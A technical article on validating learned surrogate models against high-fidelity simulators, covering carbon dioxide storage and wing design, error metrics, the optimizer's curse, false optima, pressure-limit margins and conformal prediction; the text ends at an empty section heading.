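# Validating learned surrogate models against high-fidelity simulators before acting on their recommendations

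## Simulators, surrogates and what is compared with what

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a physics simulator. Engineers use one when they want to compare thousands of possible plans, such as well positions, injection rates or wing shapes, and the simulator is too slow to run for each. They run the simulator a limited number of times, fit the surrogate to the results, search the surrogate for the plan with the best predicted outcome, and then drill, inject or build accordingly. The plan that looks best on the surrogate may do worse in the simulator, or break a safety limit there. Validating a surrogate against its simulator means finding out, before anyone acts, how far the two disagree and whether the difference is small enough for the decision.

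### What a simulator computes

Take flow underground. A reservoir simulator divides a block of rock into cells, often hundreds of thousands of them. Each cell has a porosity (the share of its volume that is open space) and a permeability (how easily fluid passes through it). The engineer adds the well controls: where each well opens into the rock, and how much it injects or produces over the years. Two physical rules do the rest. Fluid does not vanish, so whatever flows into a cell and not out again must stay there. And fluid moves from high pressure to low, faster where the permeability is higher. For groundwater, Asher, Croke and colleagues (2015), in *A review of surrogate models and their application to groundwater modeling*, write both rules as one equation:

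∇·(K∇h) = S_s ∂h/∂t + q

Here h is the hydraulic head (water pressure expressed as a height), K is the conductivity of the rock, S_s is the water that a unit volume of rock takes up when the head rises by one unit, and q is the water that wells withdraw. The left side is the net flow into a point, and the right side is the water stored there plus the water pumped out.

Carbon dioxide storage is harder to compute because the gas shares the pores with salt water, and how easily each fluid moves depends on how much of the other is present. At each time step, the computer has to solve for all the cells together and correct its answer several times. The output is the pressure and saturation (the share of the pore space that carbon dioxide fills) in every cell at each date.

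Han and Durlofsky (2026), in *Multimodal Auto-regressive Transformer Surrogate for Modeling Variable Operations and Quantifying Uncertainty*, simulate a faulted formation modelled on the Gulf of Mexico, with three stacked aquifers and a total of 330,000 cells. The target is to inject 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year through two wells for 50 years, and the simulation tracks the gas for another 50. Each well has a maximum pressure, safely below the pressure that would fracture the rock. When a well reaches it, the simulator holds the pressure there and lets the injection rate fall. One run takes about 13 minutes on 32 processor cores, which is quick for the field, but it leaves out the deformation of the rock. Finer grids and additional physics increase the time for a single run to hours or days.

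### Why one run is never enough

Waiting thirteen minutes is fine if the engineer needs one answer, but most uses of a simulator call it many times within a larger procedure. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) calls these procedures "outer-loop" processes. The two that matter most here are optimisation and uncertainty analysis.

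Optimisation needs many runs because the only way to learn what a plan does is to simulate it. Han and Durlofsky simulated 100 random injection schedules on a single map of the rock. The conventional schedule, with both wells fully open and injecting at a constant rate, hit the pressure limit and stored 92.4 million tonnes instead of the intended 100 million. Several of the random schedules reached the target, and the best of them also left less of the gas free to move after a century (60.1 million tonnes against 68.7 million). The 100 runs required about 22 hours of computing. But a schedule in this study has five adjustable numbers, and trying ten values of each in every combination would take 100,000 runs. More generally, Asher and colleagues note that the number of samples needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

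Geological uncertainty multiplies the number of runs again. Engineers don't know exactly what the rock is like between the wells, so they work with many geological realisations, each a possible map that fits the available data. Testing 1,000 plans on 50 realisations takes 50,000 runs. Narrowing down the realisations with field measurements can take far more. Han and Durlofsky used a method that proposes one description of the rock after another and tends to keep those whose predictions match the measured pressures and saturations. It needed between 1.4 and 3.2 million evaluations to converge. Run one after another at 13 minutes each, these would have taken the simulator 34 to 79 years. With a surrogate, the job took between 4 and 10.5 hours on one graphics processor.

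### Three families of surrogate

Asher and colleagues define surrogates as models that approximate the dominant features of a complex model with less computation, and they classify them by how much of the original physics they retain. Different disciplines also call surrogates metamodels, emulators, proxies or response surfaces.

A data-driven surrogate is fitted only to the simulator's inputs and outputs. The engineer runs the simulator at a chosen set of inputs, picks a flexible mathematical function, and adjusts it until it reproduces the outputs. A Gaussian process, for instance, starts with a simple trend and adds a correction based on nearby training runs. The correction makes the prediction follow a training run close to it, but fades with distance, leaving little more than the trend far from all the runs. Engineers can build such surrogates without opening the simulator's code. However,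 Asher and colleagues judge that these surrogates are not expected to perform well away from the inputs used to fit them, and that they can handle relatively few parameters.

Neural networks belong to this family, and they have eased the limit on the number of parameters since that review appeared. Han and Durlofsky's network takes in the well schedule and a three-dimensional map of the rock described by 850 underlying numbers. Training it took 4,000 simulator runs, or about 36 days of computing if run in sequence.

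Neural operators are networks that take a whole field as input, such as permeability at every point, and return another, such as pressure at every point. Jakeman and colleagues count them among surrogates, citing one that turns maps of ice thickness and friction into maps of a glacier's velocity. Since engineers usually fit them to simulator output, they too are data-driven, though some also build the governing equations into the training. There is no single best design. *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Models for Geological Carbon Sequestration* (Zingaro, Gracie and Leonenko, 2026) compared several networks and neural operators on carbon dioxide storage and found that accuracy depended strongly on the type of equation behind the output. Pressure spreads smoothly through rock while carbon dioxide advances as a front, so accuracy in predicting one is weak evidence of accuracy in predicting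 the other.

Projection-based surrogates keep the simulator's equations but reduce the number of unknowns. In the most common version, proper orthogonal decomposition, the engineer collects pressure fields from a set of simulator runs and extracts a few patterns whose weighted sums reproduce them. The engineer then substitutes these sums into the flow equation and solves only for the weights, perhaps a few dozen instead of 100,000 cell values. For confined aquifers, where the equation is linear, such models have run orders of magnitude faster than the simulator. Nonlinear problems need many more patterns and speed up much less, and the method typically requires changes to the simulator's code.

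Simplified-physics surrogates, which Asher and colleagues call multifidelity models, are simulators that use a coarser grid or leave out some process. Like the projection methods, they tend to be more accurate far from the runs used to calibrate them, because physics still constrains the answer. But a grid that is too coarse may give the wrong value for a plan and produce optima that do not exist in the detailed model.

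*A Review of Proxy Modeling Highlighting Applications for Reservoir Engineering* lists roughly 60 oil and gas applications, of which about 40 are data-driven, meaning they use functions fitted to data. These learned surrogates most need checking, because a fitted function is not guaranteed to conserve mass or stay within a pressure limit.

### Three comparisons and one overworked word

The American Bureau of Shipping's *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024) point out that a surrogate takes on all the assumptions and simplifications of the model behind it and adds limitations of its own. The gap between a surrogate's prediction and what happens in the ground therefore has several parts:

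surrogate − reality = (surrogate − simulator) + (simulator − exact solution of its equations) + (exact solution − reality)

Each bracket requires a different comparison. The engineer measures how far the surrogate strays from the simulator by giving both the same inputs and subtracting the outputs. The engineer checks how well the simulator solves its own equations by refining the grid to see whether the answer settles, or by running a problem with a known solution. Checking whether those equations, with that map of the rock, describe the actual site requires measurements from the site.

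Engineering standards call the comparison of a simulator with its equations verification, and the comparison of a simulator with reality validation. NASA's standard for models and simulations (2024) defines verification as the extent to which a model complies with its specifications and mathematical models, and validation as the degree to which it is "an accurate representation of the real world" for its intended uses.

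People who build surrogates use the word "validation" differently. Barton (2020), in *Tutorial: Metamodeling for Simulation*, writes of "validating metamodels", which are models of models. Sargent and Kleijnen (2000) proposed a method that validates a metamodel against both the simulation and the real problem, which gives two different tests the same name. Jakeman and colleagues, who want to bring machine learning into line with the standards, classify a test on separate simulator data as verification. They consider it insufficient even for that, because one test result does not show how the error responds to more data or a larger network. NASA's vocabulary is somewhat flexible, since the "referent" against which users compare a model may be another model of higher fidelity. The confusion is widespread enough that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard on terminology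 alone in 2022, as the trade magazine Machine Design reported.

Because of this ambiguity, a manager who reads that a surrogate is "validated to within 2%" may conclude that its forecasts lie within 2% of what the field will do, when the engineer meant within 2% of the simulator and nobody had compared anything with the field. From here on, validating a surrogate means comparing it with its simulator. An engineer can do this on demand, for any plan, by running the simulator once more. How well the simulator matches the field is a separate question and often the larger concern.

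### Measuring the disagreement

The usual procedure is a held-out test, in which the engineer compares the surrogate's predictions with the results of simulator runs that were not used to fit it. Han and Durlofsky generated 500 new runs for this test, each with a new map of the rock and a new injection schedule. If yᵢ is the simulator's result for run i and ŷᵢ is the surrogate's prediction, the held-out error on that run is ŷᵢ − yᵢ. Testing on new runs guards against a surrogate that has merely memorised its training data. It does not measure error outside the range and mix of inputs from which the test runs came, and a search over plans may well end up there, or at a plan that the surrogate's error makes look better than it is.

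Root-mean-square error condenses n such errors into one number in the units of the output:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² ]

A root-mean-square error (RMSE) does not show how the errors are distributed or whether they are overestimates or underestimates. An RMSE of 0.5 megapascals (MPa), about five atmospheres, can come from errors of 0.5 MPa on every plan, or from errors of 0.1 MPa on ninety-nine plans and 5 MPa on the hundredth. The direction of the error matters under a pressure limit because overestimating the pressure means injecting less than the limit allows, while underestimating it could crack the rock.

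Relative error divides the error by a reference size, which makes different outputs comparable but hides the choice of reference. Underground pressures are large, so an error divided by the pressure itself nearly always looks small. Han and Durlofsky avoid this by dividing by the range between the highest and lowest simulated pressures at their monitoring points, and report a median error of 0.21%. An engineer working to a pressure limit still needs that error in megapascals. The monitoring points lie in aquifers whose average depths differ by about 1,300 metres, and the weight of water alone accounts for about 13 MPa of pressure difference over that depth, so 0.21% is on the order of 0.03 MPa.

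R-squared measures the error against the spread of the simulator's results around their average ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than predicting the average every time. The score alone does not show how much it depends on the test set. Adding some very bad plans to the test set widens the spread of outcomes, so R² rises even though the surrogate has not improved on any plan that an operator would consider.

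### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. An operator of a carbon dioxide storage site must choose injection rates for its wells. The decision depends on two outputs, called the quantities of interest: the plan's net present value (future income minus costs, discounted to today) and the peak pressure in the rock, which must stay under a fixed limit. A simulator run takes 2 hours and a surrogate call takes 1 second.

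There are 1,000 candidate plans. Their true values, meaning the values the simulator would give, have a standard deviation of 5% of the average plan's value. The surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 2% of that average for value and 0.5 MPa for peak pressure. Across all the candidates, the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and are independent of the plans' true values. On a random held-out test, this surrogate would have an R² for value of about 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84. If the candidates' true values varied twice as much, the same errors would give an R² of about 0.96.

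Simulating every plan would take 2,000 hours, or 83 days. The surrogate evaluates all of them in under 17 minutes and recommends one, giving its predicted value and peak pressure. Running that plan in the simulator would take another 2 hours.

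## Why a search on a surrogate finds its errors

The surrogate in this example is off by about 2% on a typical plan, and its errors average zero over the 1,000 candidates. Neither figure describes its error on the plan it recommends. A plan ranks first because its true value is high, because the surrogate overrates it, or both. In this example, the surrogate overrates its top plan about nine times in ten.

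### The selection effect

Let vᵢ be the simulator's value for plan i, eᵢ the surrogate's error and pᵢ = vᵢ + eᵢ the surrogate's prediction. All three are percentages of the average plan's value, measured from that average. The true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations t and s respectively, so the predictions are also normal, with standard deviation √(s² + t²).

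Now pick the plan with the highest prediction out of n. The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution lies on average E(n) above the mean, and E(n) is about 3.24 for n = 1,000. The winning prediction therefore lies on average E(n)·√(s² + t²) above the average plan. Part of this excess is real and part is error. For independent normal quantities the split follows the variances, so a share s²/(s² + t²) of the excess is error on average. Multiplying the two gives

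overstatement = E(n) · s² / √(s² + t²)

The rest of the excess, E(n)·t²/√(s² + t²), is real. An engineer who simulated all n plans and took the best would get E(n)·t on average. The difference is what the surrogate's errors cost:

value lost = E(n) · [t − t² / √(s² + t²)]

With t = 5 and s = 2, the surrogate predicts that its best plan is worth 17.46% more than the average plan. In the simulator, that plan is worth 15.05% more, so the surrogate overstates its value by about 2.4 percentage points. The true best plan is worth 16.21% more than average, so choosing the surrogate's plan loses about 1.2 percentage points. If the average plan is worth $500 million, the forecast is about $12 million too high and the operator forgoes about $6 million.

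| Plans searched | E(n) | Surrogate's prediction for its best plan | Simulator's value for that plan | Best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | +8.3% | +7.1% | +7.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | +13.5% | +11.6% | +12.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +17.5% | +15.0% | +16.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | +26.2% | +22.6% | +24.3% |

Searching a million plans instead of 1,000 raises the overstatement from 2.4% to 3.6%, but it also raises the true value of the recommended plan by half. As long as the errors behave as assumed, the selection effect doesn't justify a narrower search, though it does make the winner's predicted value less trustworthy.

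The effect is worse when the candidates are nearly equal, because the ranking then depends mostly on the surrogate's errors. This tends to happen late in a search, after the poor plans have dropped out. If the remaining 1,000 plans differ by only t = 1%, the same surrogate overstates its top-ranked plan by 5.8%, and that plan is actually 1.4% better than the group average.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, where analysts estimate the net present value of several investments and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They suggested that the resulting disappointments may be one reason executives distrust such analyses. They also cite a forerunner, a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding in the oil industry. The company that wins an auction for drilling rights tends to be one that has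 overestimated their value.

The simplest case in "The Optimizer's Curse" has three options, each estimated with an error of one standard deviation. If the options are equally good, the true value of the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Real differences between the options reduce this shortfall. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, even though the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. The paper originally reported 0.22 for this case, and the *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced that figure.

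Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the analyst's prior expectation. In the running example, it multiplies every predicted excess by t²/(s² + t²), or 25/29, which turns the 17.5% into 15.0%. The forecast is then right on average, but the recommendation stays the same because shrinking every prediction by the same factor doesn't change their order. The correction also requires knowing s at the plan the search picked, where an engineer usually knows it least.

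Selection can favor plans the surrogate overrates even when there is only one candidate. Suppose an operator considers one new plan and adopts it only if the surrogate rates it above the current plan, whose value the operator knows exactly. The new plan is actually worse by one standard deviation of the surrogate's error. The surrogate will usually rate it below the current plan, but when the operator does adopt it, the surrogate has overrated it by 1.53 standard deviations on average, or about 3% here. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out this case for AI systems that propose and test changes to themselves, and gives the general formula above in different notation.

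All of this assumes normal errors, which are about the same size everywhere. Without that assumption, a surrogate can have an R² as close to 1 as one likes and still pick the worst candidate, as Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*. In the example, a different surrogate could predict 999 of the plans exactly but overrate the worst plan, which is about 16% below average, by 33% of the average plan's value. Its root-mean-square error would be about 1%, half that of the original surrogate, and its R² would be 0.96 instead of 0.84. But a search on it would return the worst plan every time, and a held-out test on 50 random candidates would miss the problem 95% of the time.

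### Leaving the training data

The problem is also worse when a search generates its own candidates, as many do, instead of choosing from a fixed list. A gradient search, for example, computes how the prediction changes with each input, moves the plan a small step in the direction of steepest predicted improvement, and repeats. Unless the engineer sets bounds, the plan can move far from the training runs.

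Suppose all the training runs for a carbon dioxide site used injection rates too low to bring any well to its pressure limit. In those runs the stored mass rises in proportion to the rate, and a surrogate may extend that trend to higher rates. The search then raises the rate as far as it can. In the simulator, the wells reach their pressure limit and the rates fall back, so the extra storage the surrogate predicted does not occur. Random held-out runs would not have revealed this error, because they come from the same low range of rates, where the surrogate and simulator agree closely.

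Machine-learning researchers study an extreme version of this problem called offline optimisation, where they have a fixed set of designs with known scores and cannot test any more. They usually fit a model to the data and search it for a better design. But good designs are often rare in the data, as *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) points out, so a search for high scores tends to leave the region where the model is reliable. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) makes the stronger claim that optimisers naturally move towards designs whose performance the model overestimates. One large family of methods responds by lowering high predictions far from the data, according to *ROOT* (2025).

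Ma and Zhao measured this error on a task where they knew the true score of every candidate. The candidates were 1,152 settings of a machine-learning program, and each one's true score was the program's score after training. They fitted a linear surrogate using only settings from the worse half, so it had to extrapolate to find good ones. When they accepted its choice without checking it, the predicted score was 0.43 and the real score was 0.34. The error is 22% of the range between the worst and best scores.

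*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes each aircraft wing by 38 numbers and looks for the highest ratio of lift to drag. Simulating the airflow takes about 30 processor-core hours per wing, while the surrogate, a neural network trained on earlier simulations, takes about a second. One experiment ran ten searches for each of three lift targets. Each search used only the surrogate, with 4,096 predictions, and the 32 wings with the highest predicted scores were then simulated. At the low target, none of the simulated wings returned a valid result. At least one wing did in only four of the ten searches at the middle target and five of the ten at the high target.

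In most of the failures, the program could not fill the space around the wing with a grid. In others, the airflow calculation ran out of time or crashed. The surrogate was trained only on simulations that ran to completion, so it could not predict a failure and gave these wings high scores. Yang and colleagues note that a failed simulation does not make a wing physically impossible. A different grid setting produced usable grids for 605 of the 1,913 failed shapes they retried. Still, an engineer who cannot simulate the recommended wing has only the surrogate's prediction as evidence for it.

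They also tried to predict the failures by training classifiers on past records, which allows an unusually direct comparison between ordinary test data and the output of a search. Each classifier's score is how often it ranked a failing wing as riskier than a working one, so 0.5 is chance. The classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.71 on held-out records. On wings that the searches had proposed, they scored between 0.41 and 0.75, depending on the classifier and the lift target.

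### False optima

An evolutionary search keeps a population of plans, discards the poor ones, and combines and varies the good ones to make the next generation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) states that when a surrogate scores the plans, the search is very likely to settle on a false optimum, which is an optimum of the surrogate but not of the original function. Jin illustrates this with a curve fitted to a few samples, which dips between them to a minimum that the original function does not have.

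The selection formula treats errors as independent noise on separate plans, but a false optimum is a whole region where the surrogate has the wrong shape. The surrogate scores every plan near the false peak highly, with scores rising towards the peak, so checking neighbouring plans on the surrogate will not reveal the problem.

Such regions are hard to avoid when there are many inputs and few simulator runs. Even a quadratic surface, the simplest one that can have a peak, has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients for d inputs. The wings in *WingBench* have 38 inputs, so fitting a quadratic would take at least 780 simulator runs, and it still could not represent two separate good designs. More flexible surrogates can, but they can also more easily form peaks in the gaps between the runs.

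In one search in *WingBench*, for example, an AI agent used the surrogate to help choose wings. It simulated a wing with a predicted score of 18.30 and got 16.04. The surrogate predicted that the agent's next wing would score higher, at 19.08, but its simulated score was lower, at 15.74.

Surrogates built from physics can mislead a search in the same way. Alexandrov, in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO*, warns that a design that improves under simplified flow equations may not improve under the full ones. Jin advises continuing to use the original function during the search, and methods for this differ mainly in how often and where they call it.

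### Plans that sit on a limit

In many engineering problems the best plan lies at a limit. Injecting carbon dioxide faster usually stores more of it, and only the maximum safe pressure restricts how fast an operator can inject. A search that works properly will therefore raise the injection rates until the predicted pressure reaches that maximum.

In the running example, the surrogate's pressure errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 megapascals. If true pressures just above and just below the limit are about equally common among the candidates, a plan with a predicted pressure exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of exceeding it in the simulator. An error of that size would be harmless for a plan 3 megapascals below the limit, but nothing in the search makes it stop that far away.

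Selection makes this worse. Suppose 100 of the candidate plans have a true pressure 0.5 megapascals above the limit. The surrogate underestimates the pressure by enough to let such a plan through about 16% of the time, so about 16 of them will pass. These plans inject more than the legal ones and so tend to have higher predicted values, which means the search will favour plans that should have failed the check. The value formula does not cover this, because it assumes that every candidate is allowed.

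If the simulator only reports the pressure, the re-run shows a breach. If it holds the wells at their limit, as Han and Durlofsky's does, the pressure stays safe but the plan delivers less than the surrogate predicted.

### When the errors do little harm

There are good arguments that the danger is smaller than this suggests. One is that errors common to all plans cancel when the plans are compared. A surrogate that overrates every plan by 3% still ranks them correctly. Suppose that three quarters of the error variance in the running example were common to all the plans. The remaining error would have a standard deviation of only 1%. It would add about 0.6% to the winner's predicted value, and the loss in value would be about 0.3%, both a quarter of the original figures. Ma and Zhao prove more generally that a surrogate's choice is within a given margin of the best on every possible list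 of candidates if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two plans that differ by more than that margin. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports a similar proposal from offline optimisation, which is to train models to rank designs instead of predicting their scores.

Ranking plans correctly is enough to find the one with the highest value, but not to keep a plan within a limit. If a surrogate predicts pressures 1 megapascal too low on every plan, it ranks the pressures perfectly, but a plan it places exactly at the pressure limit will exceed that limit by 1 megapascal.

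Smooth errors are also less harmful than independent ones. The surrogate usually makes nearly the same error on two similar plans, so 1,000 plans offer far fewer than 1,000 chances of a lucky error. If they formed 20 clusters of near-identical plans, E(n) would drop from 3.24 to 1.87 and the overstatement from 2.4% to 1.4%.

A surrogate error that changes slowly near a rounded peak has little effect on the value of the plan found there. Let x be the distance of an injection rate from its best setting, and let the true value fall off as ½cx². If the surrogate adds an error of gx, its peak moves to x = g/c and the plan found there loses g²/(2c), so halving the slope of the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Suppose that being 10% off the best rate lowers the plan's value by 2%, and that the error grows by 1% of the value over the same distance. The surrogate's peak is then 2.5% away from the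 true one, and the plan there loses only about 0.13% of its value.

The slope of the error matters here, and even a small error can have a steep slope if it fluctuates rapidly as the inputs change. Jakeman and colleagues therefore say that surrogates for optimisation need control over the errors in their derivatives, which are the rates at which the prediction changes with each input. For the same reason, a less accurate surrogate is sometimes better to search. *Hierarchical Surrogate Modeling for Illumination Algorithms* (2017) shows a case where the overall minimum is easier to find on a smooth approximation than on a more accurate one with many small dips.

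Smoothness is harder to rely on when the choices are discrete, such as which wells to drill. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (2015) discusses choosing which people in a network should receive a message first so that it spreads as far as possible. Even if a model has the strength of every link almost exactly right, the best choice in the model may be a poor one in the real network.

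The direction of the surrogate's error also matters. If the simulator shows a bigger improvement than the surrogate predicted, the two agree poorly, but the error hasn't harmed the search on that step. Alexandrov treats such a result as a success for optimisation, though it would count as a bad match in engineering analysis.

A weak search is also less likely to find the surrogate's errors. When the search covers only ten random plans, the overstatement in the running example is just 1.1%. But a search this small gives up more than half of the improvement over the average that a search over 1,000 plans achieves.

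The experimental results are also mixed. Ma and Zhao's random forests and nearest-neighbour models, which predict by averaging the outcomes of training runs, overrated up to a third of random candidates by more than the tolerance. Yet as the list of candidates grew, the chance that these models overrated the one they picked fell to zero, probably because an average cannot exceed the best outcome in the training data. Linear surrogates can exceed it, and their results were erratic. Two of them, fitted by the same method, overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. When each picked the candidate it rated highest from 1,000, the first never overrated its pick and the second always did.

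The surrogate in *WingBench* was also often very good. When the surrogate-only searches found a wing that the simulator could handle, its lift-to-drag ratio averaged 33.2 at the middle lift target, slightly above the 33.0 from a search that used simulator results as it went. In another search, an AI agent fitted an additional model that overpredicted by about 12% on three wings in a row, while the original surrogate stayed within 0.5% on the same wings. So a search does not always find large errors, but only running the simulator distinguished these cases from the bad ones.

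### Scoring the plan on a second surrogate

An engineer might fit a second surrogate to a separate set of simulator runs and use it, rather than the surrogate that picked the plan, to predict the plan's value. This removes the part of the error that comes from the particular runs in the first set. Any flaw that both surrogates share remains.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how large that remainder can be. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that used a fitted model to assign treatments, discounts or places to people, all but two also used a model to estimate the benefit. The defences offered for this practice were that the models were accurate on held-out data, or that separate data had been used for choosing and for evaluating. Bastani and colleagues construct examples where all the usual defences hold and the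 estimated benefit is still wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Two models of the same type can share a bias because neither can represent the true relationship, or because the fitting procedure pulls both towards cautious values where data are scarce. Even if this bias is small on the original data, it may be large on the choices an optimiser makes.

They then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above what random placement achieves. The standard method estimated gains of about 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%. The real gains need not be zero, and after seeing the critique, one of the teams that had published these estimates established gains by a method that needs no model of the outcomes.

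An engineer with a surrogate can run the recommended plan in the simulator, but people placing refugees cannot send the same family to two cities and compare the outcomes.

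## Working out how accurate the surrogate must be

No surrogate matches its simulator exactly, so comparing the two is of little use without a tolerance, which is the largest surrogate error acceptable for the decision at hand. The engineer should set the tolerance before testing, because afterwards it is easy to choose a figure that the surrogate happens to meet.

Asher and colleagues found few well-accepted criteria for assessing surrogates, and they repeat earlier advice to validate the whole analysis that uses the surrogate, not just the surrogate. Jakeman and colleagues call acceptance criteria subjective and leave them to the people who will rely on the model. They suggest that a forecast of sea-level rise from melting ice might need a precision of 1% of the mean, while aerospace design might need far greater precision.

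It is tempting to adopt a round number instead, such as an R² above 0.95. But the same R² can cost very different amounts of money. Suppose the operator in the running example searches 1,000 plans and will accept a loss of L = 0.5% of the average plan's value ($2.5 million out of $500 million) because of the surrogate's errors. Solving the earlier formula for the value lost gives the largest error the operator can accept:

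s = t · √[ (t / (t − L/E(n)))² − 1 ]

| Spread of true values between plans (t) | Largest acceptable error (s) | R² at that error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.83% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 1.27% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 1.78% | 0.97 |

Requiring an R² of 0.95 is stricter than necessary when the plans are similar and too lenient when they vary widely. The surrogate in the example has an error of 2% and a spread of 5%, so it does not meet the operator's tolerance and needs to improve by about a third.

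### Choosing between plans

Often the choice comes down to two plans. Suppose that plan A is worth 3% more than plan B in the simulator. The surrogate puts B first if it overrates B, relative to A, by more than 3%. If each error has a standard deviation s, and the two errors have a correlation r, then their difference has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − r)). For normal errors with no average bias between the plans,

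P(wrong order) = Φ( −gap / (s√(2(1 − r))) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below z. With s = 2% and independent errors, the surrogate gets the order wrong about 14% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that drops to about 1%.

Turning the formula round gives a tolerance. To keep the risk of a wrong order at 5%, the surrogate's error can be no larger than this:

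| Gap between the plans | Independent errors | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.43% | 0.61% | 0.96% |
| 3% | 1.29% | 1.82% | 2.88% |
| 5% | 2.15% | 3.04% | 4.81% |

The correlation matters as much as the error. It tends to be high for plans that share the same wells and differ slightly in their rates, but such plans also tend to have similar values, so the gap between them shrinks too. Instead of estimating s and r separately, an engineer can simulate some pairs of plans like those the search will compare and measure the surrogate's error in predicting the difference within each pair. The spread of those errors is the denominator in the formula.

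Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition*, recommend measuring rank correlation because a surrogate with low absolute error can still rank designs badly and lead to poor choices. But a high rank correlation over a whole test set is weak evidence that the surrogate can rank similar designs, since most pairs in a random test set are far apart and easy to rank. The surrogate in the running example would have a rank correlation of about 0.92 with the simulator, yet it would put two plans 1% apart in the wrong order about 36% of the time.

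A mistake becomes more likely as the number of competing plans grows. If 20 plans are each 3% worse than the best one, the chance that the surrogate ranks at least one of them above it is at most 20 times the chance for a single pair. Keeping the total risk at 5% means allowing 0.25% per pair. This requires an error of no more than 0.76% if the errors are independent, or 1.7% if r = 0.8. The bound is conservative because a single error may put several plans ahead of the best one at once.

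Averaging can loosen the accuracy required on each geological realisation. Operators usually judge a plan by its mean value over many realisations, and surrogate errors that vary independently between them mostly cancel. With 50 realisations and a 2% error on each, the error in the mean would be 0.28% if the errors were independent and 1.4% if they had a correlation of 0.5. The tolerance applies to the mean, so testing the surrogate on single realisations may make it look less accurate than it is for this decision.

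Statisticians call the study of such choices ranking and selection. Robert Bechhofer proposed in 1954 that the experimenter should first name the smallest difference worth detecting. Options closer than that to the best lie in an "indifference zone", where picking one of them instead of the best does too little harm to matter. The procedure must find the best option with, say, 95% probability only when it leads by at least the chosen difference. An operator who does not mind losing $5 million on a $500 million project has an indifference zone of 1% and can read the required error off the first row of the table.

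The theory applies only partly, because it deals with random noise, which averages out over repeated measurements. A surrogate usually makes the same error each time it is given the same input, so reducing that error requires more training runs or a better model, and choosing between options with similar predicted results requires running the simulator.

### Staying within a limit

For an upper limit on pressure, the accuracy needed depends on how close the prediction is to the limit, and only underestimates are dangerous. Suppose the surrogate predicts a peak pressure 0.3 MPa below the limit, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.5 MPa, as in the running example. The plan breaks the limit if the surrogate has underestimated the pressure by more than 0.3 MPa, or 0.6 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the probability of this is Φ(−0.6), or about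 27%.

To bring the risk down to 5%, the operator has to leave a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, which is 0.82 MPa. A risk of 1% takes 1.16 MPa. If the surrogate also underestimates the pressure by some amount b on average, the margin has to cover that too:

margin = b + z·s

where z is 1.645 for a 5% risk and 2.326 for 1%. If the operator can spare only 0.3 MPa, the same equation gives the tolerance instead. With no average bias, the surrogate's error must be below 0.18 MPa.

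Suppose injection has raised the pressure by 10 MPa at the limit, and this rise is roughly proportional to the injection rate. A margin of 0.82 MPa then reduces the allowable injection rate by about 8%. Halving the surrogate's error would recover about 4%, which the operator can weigh against the cost of more training runs.

The acceptable risk depends on whether the operator will run the plan in the simulator before using it in the field. If so, a 27% chance of a breach may be fine, because a failed run takes two hours and the operator can try again with a lower rate. If the plan goes straight to the field, the margin is the only protection against the surrogate's error. Standards bodies likewise tend to ask for more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm.

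The 0.5 MPa in this calculation also came from random candidates, so the margin may be too small for the plans a search returns.

An engineer who doubts that the errors are normally distributed can set the margin from the surrogate's actual errors. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) does this for car designs, using a surrogate that predicts injury measures in milliseconds, while a full simulation takes hours. The method, conformal prediction, measures the surrogate's errors on a calibration set of simulator runs. It finds the margin that about 95% of those errors fall within, then adds that margin above and below each new prediction to form an interval. Designers can then send candidates near a safety threshold for full simulation.

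A pressure limit needs only one side of the interval. Suppose the engineer has 19 calibration runs, kept separate from the training data, and sets the margin equal to the surrogate's largest underestimate among them. A 20th run drawn in the same way has at most a 1 in 20 chance of a larger underestimate, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Lowering that chance to 1 in 100 by this method takes 99 calibration runs.

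The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With only 19 runs, there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the margin covers fewer than 90% of future cases. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses this problem. It also points out that aerospace certification requires more than a global error figure, and argues that a surrogate should return intervals instead of single numbers. The bigger difficulty here is that the guarantee assumes future cases are drawn in the same way as the calibration runs, and a plan found by a search is not.

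### Surrogates that err on the safe side

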